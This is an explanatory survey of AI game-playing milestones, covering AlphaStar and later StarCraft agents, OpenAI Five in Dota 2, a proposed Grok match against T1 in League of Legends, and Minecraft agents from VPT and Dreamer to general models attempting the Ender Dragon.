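Both the start and end dates are uncertain. The start date is based on Korzekwa's impression, after talking to people who write StarCraft programs, that a program could already beat a new player without cheating when the original game came out. The end date is that of AlphaStar's win over MaNa, which was in a different game, StarCraft II. AlphaStar also had a speed advantage in that match, which Korzekwa had criticized. If the range of human skill ends at the world champion, AI had not finished crossing it in 2019.

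The estimate also doesn't show how uneven progress was. Vinyals and colleagues write that before AlphaStar, no StarCraft program had beaten even strong casual players. AlphaStar then rose from the top 16% to the top 0.2% in 44 days of league training. Someone who assumed steady progress from 1998 would have been badly surprised by 2019.

### Later systems and general models

Groups other than DeepMind have also trained specialist agents for StarCraft II. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two later ones, StarCraft Commander and TStarBot-X, but doesn't give their results against people. It is therefore unclear whether a specialist has since beaten a champion under even conditions. AlphaStar's ladder games remain the best-documented result against humans for an agent with limits on both its view and its speed.

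General models have mostly played an easier version of the game against easier opponents. Many studies use a text interface, which drops the fine control of units and turns StarCraft into a high-level strategy problem, according to *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026). These studies barely test the combat skill at the center of the AlphaStar dispute. In an early study, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games against level 5 of the built-in AI. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) added a model that predicts the results of an action before the system takes it, and reported win-rate gains of 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7.

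Ma and colleagues tried to solve the problem of thinking time by having GPT-6 Astra make plans and Jev, the fast decision model from the arcade tests, choose actions while the game kept running. Astra typically took about 28 seconds to make a plan, and Jev took 0.4 seconds to choose an action. The pair won all four of their games against the built-in AI at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the strongest level at which it doesn't cheat. They played one game at level 8, where the built-in AI has a vision advantage, and lost it without ordering an attack.

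Jev's attempt to play alone shows why delayed consequences are hard to handle. A new base costs 400 minerals, but Jev kept buying cheaper things and was never seen with more than 335. The harness offered only actions Jev could afford, so it never offered a new base, and Jev stayed on one base for 20 minutes against a level 2 opponent. Once Astra's plan called for expansion, the harness blocked other purchases until there were enough minerals. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the harness, so planning may not account for all of the improvement. The combined system still had poor fine control and won only 7 of 105 small battles.

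The strongest general-model result comes from having the model write a program to play the game. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), GPT-6 Astra started with an empty file and tested its code against the game. The finished program then played on unseen maps without further help from the model. Three such programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games against "Cheater: Insane", the hardest built-in AI. Programs written by an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, won none. Some forecasters won't count this as a general model playing StarCraft, because the model does nothing during the match.

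None of these experiments had human opponents, and beating the built-in AI is a poor substitute for beating people. DeepMind put the built-in AI's "Elite" level at around the human Gold league, four leagues below Grandmaster. A specialist agent called TStarBots had already beaten the built-in AI's cheating levels in 2018. Still, an agent can progress quickly from beating the built-in AI to beating professionals. On 3 November 2018, DeepMind showed recordings of AlphaStar beating the hardest built-in AI. Asked whether people could play against it that day, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said it was still a bit early. AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO 39 days later.

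## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and the League of Legends challenge

While DeepMind was working on StarCraft II, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, which DeepMind's AlphaStar never did in StarCraft II, but the match used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI retired the system that month, so how it would have done in the full game is unknown. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a test in a similar game, League of Legends, with a much stricter interface.

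### Why long matches and teamwork looked hard

Each Dota player controls one character, called a hero, with a unique set of abilities. Players earn gold by killing enemy heroes and the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base, and spend it on equipment. As in StarCraft, they can't see most of the map.

A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions per match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. As in StarCraft II, it is hard to tell which choices led to a win. Many researchers thought that learning over such long periods would require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones. When OpenAI introduced the system in June 2018,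 it admitted that its own team had thought so too (OpenAI, 2018).

Teamwork makes it even harder to assign credit. If five heroes win a fight together, all five benefit, including one who did nothing useful. Good team play can also make a player's own results look worse, for example when the player stops collecting gold to help attack a tower.

### How OpenAI Five learned

Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The copies had the same parameters (about 159 million) but separate memories, and they could not send each other messages. Each copy received about 16,000 values describing the game, such as the position and health of every visible unit, and output a command. Hand-written rules handled some other decisions, including which equipment to buy and which abilities to improve.

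OpenAI Five learned through self-play, starting from random behavior. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat strategies it had stopped using. Unlike AlphaStar, it never imitated human games. OpenAI used human data only to vary the equipment heroes carried in training, based on what people usually buy.

Rewarding only wins would have given the system very little to learn from, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for signs of progress, a technique called reward shaping. A hero received 0.006 points for each unit of gold it earned and lost 1 point when it died. Every hero on the team received 5 points when the team won and 6 when it destroyed one of the enemy's barracks. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful that late rewards would otherwise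 have far outweighed early ones. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 points. Training also subtracted the other team's average reward, so the two teams couldn't both gain by avoiding each other.

To encourage teamwork, OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit", τ, which controlled how much heroes shared their rewards:

r = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero gets 7.6 points and the others get 0.6 each. With τ = 1, all five get 2. OpenAI began with a low τ, which helped heroes learn to fight individually, and raised it to 1 during training.

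In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the extra rewards used for reward shaping and trained a system only on wins and losses. It still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more practice. OpenAI never tested whether a system could reach professional level without reward shaping.

The system also had to account for distant consequences. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a future reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Berner and colleagues describe the resulting planning horizon as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the length of a step, here 0.133 seconds. A reward H seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9993, H is about three minutes. OpenAI eventually raised H to 14 minutes, or a γ of about 0.99984.

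A skilled version of OpenAI Five with a three-minute horizon won more games after the researchers continued its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning could connect actions with consequences many minutes later. The final increase to 14 minutes may not have mattered, since a later system reached the same skill with a horizon of six minutes.

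### Surgery and the cost of training

Dota's developer, Valve, changes the game often, and OpenAI kept adding features that its system hadn't handled before. Starting again after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed techniques it called "surgery" for changing the network without losing what it had learned. For example, to add a new input, such as the time until a bonus appears, the team started the weights connecting it to the rest of the network at zero. The network behaved exactly as before until further training taught it to use the new input. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, and it switched to a new version of Dota eight days before playing the world champions.

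By that match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 calculations. This figure covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of the run. The other processors mostly ran practice games and chose the heroes' actions in them. The system trained for 180 days within the ten months, and OpenAI (2019) estimates that it played 45,000 years of Dota in that time.

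After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch using the final settings. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Surgery had saved the project much time, but it had also left the original system weaker than it could have been. Rerun needed about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five did, which shows that reaching a milestone again can take much less computing once developers know what works.

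### From The International to OG

In June 2018, OpenAI aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, Dota's world championship, though it warned that it might not succeed. It missed that goal by about eight months. These are OpenAI Five's main matches from that August onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2–1 |
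| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Big God, at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, reigning world champions | 2–0 |

According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results*, paiN Gaming was one of the world's top 18 teams and had already been knocked out of the tournament when it played OpenAI Five. Both of OpenAI Five's defeats at The International lasted more than 45 minutes, which fits Berner and colleagues' description of the system's early style. It favored large group fights over gathering resources. It could win quickly if it got ahead, but if opponents avoided those fights, it fell behind and lost slowly. The researchers had made hurried changes to the training settings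 in the last few days before the tournament, and later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose them.

OpenAI attributes the later improvement to eight times as much training computation. The system that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at The International, although the games used a newer version of Dota that the older system hadn't trained on.

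WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG used an unusual line-up in the first game to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. OpenAI Five won that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

Two games against OG are a small sample, since an evenly matched team would win both about a quarter of the time. But OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against four professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019, which an evenly matched team would do about once in 4,000 attempts. This streak shows that OpenAI Five was clearly better than professionals in general. It is less certain that it was better than the very best teams, because OG was the only world champion among the four.

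### How people found weaknesses

OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot. When a test player began beating that bot consistently, OpenAI varied the training games more, and the player started to lose.

Giving OpenAI Five bad heroes was another way to beat it. In the third game of the match on 5 August, OpenAI (2018) let the audience pick the system's line-up, and the audience deliberately picked a bad one. The system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost after about 36 minutes.

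At The International, both human teams trapped the AI's heroes in situations they didn't know how to escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*. This is a common problem with self-play, because a system that never traps its own heroes in a certain way gets no practice at escaping.

OpenAI let the public play the final version online from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could still exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. These wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly started. Excluding all the abandoned games, its win rate is still 99.0%.

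Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won the other 42 games, so some teams won more than once. Berner and colleagues don't explain how, so the repeat winners may have found a repeatable exploit or may simply have been very good. Unlike the people who met AlphaStar on the StarCraft ladder, these players knew they were facing a machine and could look for its flaws. But they had only four days to do so, which isn't long for a game this complicated.

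### The full game that OpenAI Five never played

The small hero pool was the most important restriction on the OG match. Before a normal match, players choose from all the heroes, and much of the strategy is in picking heroes that work well together or counter the other team's choices. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to form two teams of five from 117 heroes, but only 4,900,896 from 17, so OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning for every pair of teams in advance and use the results to choose its heroes.

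The rules also excluded several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. OG had to give up most of the heroes and combinations that professionals know, while OpenAI Five had trained for this reduced version of the game. In 2018, when the hero pool was even smaller, OpenAI wrote that the restriction made the game very different from Dota at the highest level.

Whether OpenAI Five could have learned the remaining heroes is unclear. In one small experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. Berner and colleagues suggest that a system with the larger pool might reach a similar level with about 20% more training. But when OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 before the OG match, the system's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of Dota players after several weeks. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach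 professional level before the match. The second result is more relevant to expert play, because early training mostly teaches the basics and the difficulty of learning more heroes may come later.

On 15 April 2019, two days after beating OG, OpenAI announced that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor. OpenAI thought the problem with additional heroes was solvable but hadn't investigated the cause. Researchers later worked on varied line-ups in Honor of Kings, a similar five-against-five game. Luo and colleagues describe a system that learned through self-play on a planned sequence of training tasks and combined what several networks had learned into a single network. Their work makes a full-roster Dota system more plausible, but nobody has shown one beating champions.

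OpenAI Five reached record level at a restricted version of Dota 2. A forecast that AI would beat the world champions in a public match came true in April 2019 if it allowed a reduced hero pool. A forecast about the full game remains unresolved, because OpenAI stopped before trying the full game.

### Musk's challenge to T1

League of Legends has the same team size and basic aim as Dota 2. In November 2025, Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote on X that he was confident Grok 5 could beat the best human team. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that he named T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, and wanted the match played in 2026. Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no sharper than 20/20, and would not be allowed to react or click faster than a professional player.

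T1 replied, "We are ready. Are you?", with an animated image of its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, holding a finger to his lips. At a news conference in Seoul that December, Faker said he believed T1 could win.

Faker later discussed the challenge on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, Lee warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker if Grok had no limit on its reactions. Faker said the two sides would set one, since a machine that instantly dodged every attack would make the contest meaningless. He wanted judgment and positioning to decide it. He thought AI couldn't fully match human intuition, which he described as a person's accumulated experience. But he said he was prepared to lose.

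IBTimes Australia called the match "scheduled for 2026", but reported in the same article that nobody had confirmed a date as of April. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, hadn't commented officially on hosting it. Players on the Korean server suspected that mysterious accounts with high win rates were being used to train an AI, but xAI hadn't confirmed this.

As of 28 November 2026, with about a month of Musk's year left, there was no public sign that T1 and xAI had played or set a date. *T1, 레드불 리그서 유럽 3팀 연달아 상대…레클레스는 Karmine Corp와 만날 수도* (정, 2026) reported that day that T1 planned to play an exhibition on 5 December against three human teams from Europe, Karmine Corp, G2 and Movistar KOI.

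T1 was also less clearly "the best team" by then. Mein-MMO's *Der beste deutsche Spieler fordert legendären Faker heraus, gewinnt mit seinem Team* (2026) reports that G2 knocked T1 out of the Mid-Season Invitational, a major international tournament, that summer. If Grok beat T1, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had beaten the best team in the world, unless both sides had agreed in advance how to choose the opponent.

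### What the Dota result covers

| Condition | OpenAI Five against OG | Grok 5 against T1, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Specialist agent trained only on Dota 2 | General model; no stated limit on League training |
| View | Game data on everything visible to its team, all at once | Camera pointed at a monitor, 20/20 vision |
| Controls | Direct commands, at most 7.5 per second | Clicks no faster than a professional's; device not stated |
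| Reaction time | 217 milliseconds on average | No faster than a professional; no figure stated |
| Characters | 17 of 117 | Not stated |
| Other restrictions | Several items removed; hand-written rules for purchases | Not stated |
| Control of the team | Five copies of one network | Not stated |
| Opponent | Reigning world champions | Best human team; Musk named T1 |
| Format | Best of three | Not stated |
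| Date | 13 April 2019 | Some time in 2026; no day announced |

The Dota result shows that an AI can coordinate five characters, plan over many minutes and act on incomplete information well enough to beat champions, without needing extremely fast reactions. OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged 80 milliseconds in June 2018 but 217 by the time it played OG. Berner and colleagues cite a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in simple laboratory tests, and think people are probably slower during a match. OpenAI Five's reaction time also stayed in the same range however chaotic the game became. Grok could have a similar advantage if its limit were set at a professional's best reaction time.

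The Dota result provides almost no evidence about how well an AI can play through a camera. OpenAI gave its system game data instead of images partly because it wanted to study strategy, and partly because producing images for every training game would have taken many times more computation. Berner and colleagues don't think the difference gave their system a significant advantage, but it removed a lot of work that human players have to do. 飯田 (2026) reports in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* that Faker switched his view of the map 20 times in seven seconds in a video of his screen posted by the official League of Legends esports account. OpenAI Five received all its visible information at every step without having to look around. Grok would have to move its view as Faker does, recognize what appears and decide what to do, all within the time limit.

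That speed would be very difficult for the general models in the real-time tests described earlier, some of which needed many seconds for each response. Musk's reported conditions don't forbid xAI from training a smaller, faster network on millions of League matches and calling it part of Grok 5. The match would then be much closer to OpenAI Five's, except that the system would see the game through a camera instead of receiving game data. To test whether a general model can play League of Legends at championship level, the rules would have to limit how much League-specific training Grok receives and specify which model chooses the actions during play.

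## Minecraft: agents trained for the game

Minecraft sets no goal, so researchers training agents for it had to choose one, and many chose finding a diamond. The game tracks what players carry, so a program can check for a diamond without a human judge. This gave researchers something like the clear result of a StarCraft match.

### From a log to a diamond

A player starts with nothing, breaks a tree into logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and builds a crafting table, where they can make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Players call this sequence the technology tree.

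Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, among lava and monsters. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to get one, which is 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

A system that learns only by trial and error can fail to collect even one log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that breaking off a log takes 60 consecutive attack inputs. If an untrained agent presses attack at random half the time, its chance of getting a log from 60 inputs is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18.

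The diamond became a standard test through a series of competitions called MineRL. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed the first in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* and offered entrants more than 60 million recorded examples of human actions. They wanted to encourage methods that learn from people and need little practice of their own. No team obtained a diamond that year, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and the organizers planned to set the same task again. Baker and colleagues cite two 2020 projects outside the competition whose agents, using simplified controls, found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts.

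### Video PreTraining

The web has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project trained a network, called an "inverse dynamics model", to infer the players' actions from video. The team trained it on 1,962 hours of play by people they paid, whose keypresses and mouse movements were recorded by software.

This network uses video from after an action as well as before it. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player probably pressed the key that opens it. Predicting what a player will do next is much harder, because it depends on what the player intends. On recordings kept out of training, the network's key-press accuracy was 90.6%.

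The team collected about 270,000 hours of web video, kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, and used the inverse dynamics model to label every frame with an action. A second network then learned to imitate the players using only past frames. It played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

OpenAI trained this network further on videos of people starting new worlds, and then with reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, one step beyond finding diamonds. It played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or some 194,000 hours. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent's behavior close to the imitation network's. Without that penalty, it forgot how to do the later steps before it got far enough to need them and never progressed past crafting tables.

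Baker and colleagues gave the agent nearly the same interface a human player has. Its only input was the screen, shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. It acted 20 times per second using a mouse and keyboard, which it also used to drag items around in the crafting menus. Blocks took as long to break as they do for a human player.

### What "human-level" meant

The VPT paper says that its agents reach human-level performance on "many tasks", so it would be easy to come away thinking that AI had reached human level at Minecraft. The results on the diamond pickaxe task are much narrower:

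| Item | Agent's success rate | Success rate of people with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent did better than these people at getting iron pickaxes and diamonds, but it made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, only about a fifth as often. About four in five of the people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so about one in eight times after finding a diamond.

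The people in this comparison may not have been experts. OpenAI recruited its players through a freelancing site, with an advertisement that read "Prior experience in Minecraft not necessary", and picked the first ten at random from the applicants. The paper calls them proficient, and some may have been very good, but it gives no measure of their skill, such as a speedrun time.

The time limit also favored the agent. The human success rates appear to include only what people achieved in the first ten minutes of their 20-minute sessions. More than half of the full sessions ended without a diamond pickaxe. The agent had practised the ten-minute version more than a million times. It also played with a brighter screen setting than the people did, which may have helped in caves.

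VPT arguably matched a group of paid players at finding a diamond within ten minutes, but this is far from expert play of the whole game. An expert can also build a farm or a castle on request, while Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not take requests for particular tasks. In one experiment, they trained the imitation network on 420 hours of people building simple houses, then measured how many tools and other items it made, which are much easier to count than good houses.

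### DreamerV3 and learning without human examples

VPT needed data from human play to get started. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which found diamonds without using any human data.

DreamerV3 learns a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen after each action, including any reward. Two other networks learn from these predictions. The "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the "actor" chooses actions that should increase it. The actor trains on predicted sequences of 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second of Minecraft. During play, it picks each action directly, without using the world model to compare possible futures, although people sometimes describe DreamerV3's method as planning.

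DreamerV3 received one point for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond. These intermediate rewards matter because the agent gives little weight to distant rewards. Its γ is 0.997, so the formula from the Dota section gives a planning horizon of 0.05 / (1 − 0.997), or about 17 seconds. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. DreamerV3 didn't copy human players, but it relied on people to choose which items to reward on the way to the diamond.

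They had also made the game easier to control:

- The agent could craft an item with a single command, without using the menus.
- It received exact counts of its items along with a 64 × 64 image.
- The game held the jump key down for it.
- Breaking a block didn't require holding a key down for as long. The researchers took this setting from earlier work, and their paper doesn't say how much faster blocks broke.

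The paper also cites the 20 minutes that experienced players need to get diamonds, but those players had to break blocks at normal speed and use the menus.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, which is the basis for the paper's claim that DreamerV3 finds diamonds "reliably". This shows that the training method works consistently, but the resulting agents still don't play well enough to find a diamond in most episodes. By the end of training, they found one in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250.

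DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games. It still learned a separate network for each task, as Luo and colleagues point out, so the agent that finds diamonds in Minecraft can't play Atari.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

Two years later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried the reverse, training an agent on recordings of human play with no practice in the game. They were motivated partly by robots, which can do damage while learning by trial and error.

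Dreamer 4 learned from the 2,541 hours of paid human play that OpenAI had released. It first trained a world model to predict the video that would follow each action, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model. It did not play the real game until it was tested. A person attempted 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall, and completed 14. But the world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

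In the test, Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard and had 60 minutes per episode. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond figure is based on about seven successes in 1,000 episodes, so the true rate could easily be half or double. Dreamer 4 also had help with strategy from a fixed list of instructions specifying which item to get next.

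The Dreamer 4 paper says that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms "OpenAI's VPT offline agent" with 100 times less data. That agent is the version of VPT that only imitated videos, and it rarely got past making sticks. The version with reinforcement learning found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, in a sixth of the time. The "100 times" figure also overstates the difference in training data, because it counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. OpenAI trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

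### Comparing the diamond results

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used | 1,962 hours with recorded actions; about 70,000 hours of web video | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Practice in the game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| View | 128 × 128 image | 64 × 64 image, item counts, health and hunger | 640 × 360 image |
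| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with one-command crafting and easier block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes; ends if the agent dies | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Human comparison in the paper | 15% of people with the same goal | About 20 minutes for experienced players | About 20 minutes for experienced players |

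At these rates, VPT would need about 50 minutes of play for each episode with a diamond, DreamerV3 up to 125 hours and Dreamer 4 about 143 hours.

Success rates in Minecraft fell sharply after 2022 because later researchers were trying to use less human data or less practice, and they accepted a lower success rate in exchange. The trend is therefore almost no help in forecasting when a team that used every available method could reach expert level.

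The date on which AI "found a diamond in Minecraft" also depends on what counts. It could be 2020 for a rare success with simplified controls, 2022 for success with a mouse and keyboard, 2023 for learning without human examples, or 2025 for learning without playing. Counting a single success would set a very low bar, since an agent with a 0.4% success rate has about an 87% chance of finding at least one diamond in 500 attempts.

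### From one game to many

In 2025, three years after VPT's release, Hafner and colleagues still called it the strongest mouse-and-keyboard Minecraft agent in the literature. Several groups have also been training single networks to play many games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses the Gemini model to follow instructions in open-world games, including *No Man's Sky*. NitroGen extends VPT's idea to other games by recovering players' controller inputs from web videos. It plays games as different as *The Witcher 3* and *Rocket League*.

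According to *HiSTEVE 1.0* (October 2026), a paper on open-world game agents, networks trained on many games often lose precise control and become less reliable over long tasks. Both are serious problems for finding a diamond, because the agent has to use menus precisely and keep making progress for many minutes.

In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that most agents built for games are better at acting than at planning. These agents need small, fast networks to press keys many times per second, which leaves less capacity for reasoning. The researchers recorded 100 expert players for 5,000 hours across 21 games and used the recordings to test 47 models, including game agents and general models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. The models found it harder to plan future actions and break down goals than to choose the current action. Telling them the player's medium-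 and long-term goals raised their scores on planning future actions by 7.2 percentage points.

Multiple-choice questions test how well a model plays only indirectly, though Wang and colleagues found that models with higher scores also tended to succeed more often in real games. *GameWorld* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness in actual play. In a simple copy of Minecraft, an agent made a series of sensible moves and collected some of what it needed, but fell short of its target.

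Many of the tests on real games are also too small to show whether an agent is reliable. Wang and colleagues note that the reported success rates for Lumine, another agent for open-world games, were based on only three attempts per scene. An agent that succeeds half the time would have a one in eight chance of scoring 100% on a scene.

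## Minecraft: general models, the final boss and the speedrun record

After DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind Video PreTraining, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon would be an even bigger target for AI. In autumn 2026 several teams tried to do this with general models. One model, using ordinary computer controls, gathered some of the items it needed and then lost them. A pair of models killed the dragon in under nine minutes, and a team of four agents took more than 27 hours. The slow win is much better evidence of ability than the fast one because of what people gave each system before it started.

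### From an empty inventory to the dragon

A player who starts with nothing usually takes these steps:

1. Collect wood and make tools, up to an iron pickaxe.
2. Get obsidian, a hard block that forms where water meets lava, build a frame from it and light the frame. This opens a portal to the Nether, a dimension full of lava and monsters.
3. Find a fortress in the Nether and kill blazes, flying monsters that drop blaze rods.
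4. Kill Endermen, tall monsters that teleport, for their ender pearls.
5. Grind the rods into powder and combine it with the pearls to make Eyes of Ender.
6. Throw Eyes into the air and watch which way they fly. They lead to a stronghold, an underground structure that contains another portal.
7. Fill the portal's twelve slots with Eyes and enter the End, where the dragon lives.
8. Destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, then kill it.

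Players normally drop everything they are carrying when they die, and the items vanish after a few minutes, so a mistake at step 7 can send a player back to step 3.

### GPT-6 Astra at the screen

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra the interface closest to a human player's. According to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026), Astra used the computer's own interface in a 141-hour test.

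Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) reports that Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm, collected six blaze rods, and killed more than six Endermen for three pearls. Six rods make enough powder for twelve Eyes of Ender, but each Eye also needs a pearl, so Astra had enough materials for only three.

Astra put its valuables in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes next to players, then blew up the chest and Astra's bed. Players who die return to the last bed they slept in, so Astra lost its respawn point as well as its items, and it never reached the dragon.

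Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* quotes Vals AI as saying that the model "appeared defeated", because it did almost nothing but grow potatoes for the next several hours. Infobae rightly warns that this behavior doesn't show frustration or sadness. Growing food is a sensible way to start again, but the model did it for too long.

Astra also misidentified objects on the screen. It mistook sugarcane for a creeper, and after chasing pigs for a night, it wrote a note not to "waste another night chasing dark pink pixels". A system that receives the name of every nearby object can't make these mistakes.

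The press reports don't give the seed, the difficulty or the cost. Tom's Hardware puts Astra's 24-hour run through the puzzle game *Portal* at $571. At that rate, the 141-hour Minecraft run would have cost about $3,350, but the two runs may have used tokens at very different speeds. Another of Astra's notes mentions "keepInventory", a setting that lets players keep their items when they die. If Vals AI turned it on, Astra had some protection players don't normally have.

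### Remembering a long game

A model that plays for days can't fit everything it has seen in its context window, so its harness has to store some of it elsewhere. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this storage matters. It divided the path to the dragon into 24 milestones and gave each model up to 36,000 game steps. Death was a major setback in this test, because it reset the player's changes to the world as well as their inventory.

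Their harness saved screenshots, actions and locations in a searchable set of files, where the model also kept its own plans and reusable procedures. These are the average numbers of milestones over three worlds:

| Model | No lasting memory | Best rival memory system | Su and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |

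Given lasting memory, Astra did much better than the other two models, but without it all three were almost equally bad. Testing them only without memory would have missed most of the difference between them. Astra also completed a separate diamond task in all three worlds.

Killing a blaze and killing an Enderman appear to come after the sixteenth milestone. Vals AI's run therefore got further than any of these, though it had much more time.

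### Playing through Mineflayer

Both runs that killed the dragon used Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character. A program can use Mineflayer to read the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and to make the character dig, craft or attack. A plugin finds routes around obstacles.

This removes much of the difficulty that Astra had when playing from the screen. A program can find every piece of iron ore within 16 blocks without having to look for it as a person would. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) acknowledges that Mineflayer reveals blocks behind solid rock and even the dragon's internal state, and describes playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard as much harder.

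Mineflayer doesn't decide what to do, so someone has to write a program that gets from collecting wood to killing the dragon, or a model has to work out how to do it. An earlier system called Voyager had a language model write Mineflayer programs and save the useful ones, but according to Faldor and colleagues, the long tasks in this line of research were mostly ones like making diamond tools.

### A dragon in 8 minutes 43 seconds

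On 20 September 2026, the engineer Ronak Malde published a run in which Astra and Jev, the fast decision model from the StarCraft experiments, killed the dragon in 8 minutes 43 seconds. According to ASCII.jp (2026), Astra planned and Jev chose actions such as digging or attacking while the game kept running, much as in those experiments. Mineflayer carried out the actions.

Malde's harness called Astra 35 times and Jev 131 times, for a total of $0.97. Jev made a choice about once every four seconds. Ordinary software must have handled most of the movement between choices, which a human speedrunner has to do by hand.

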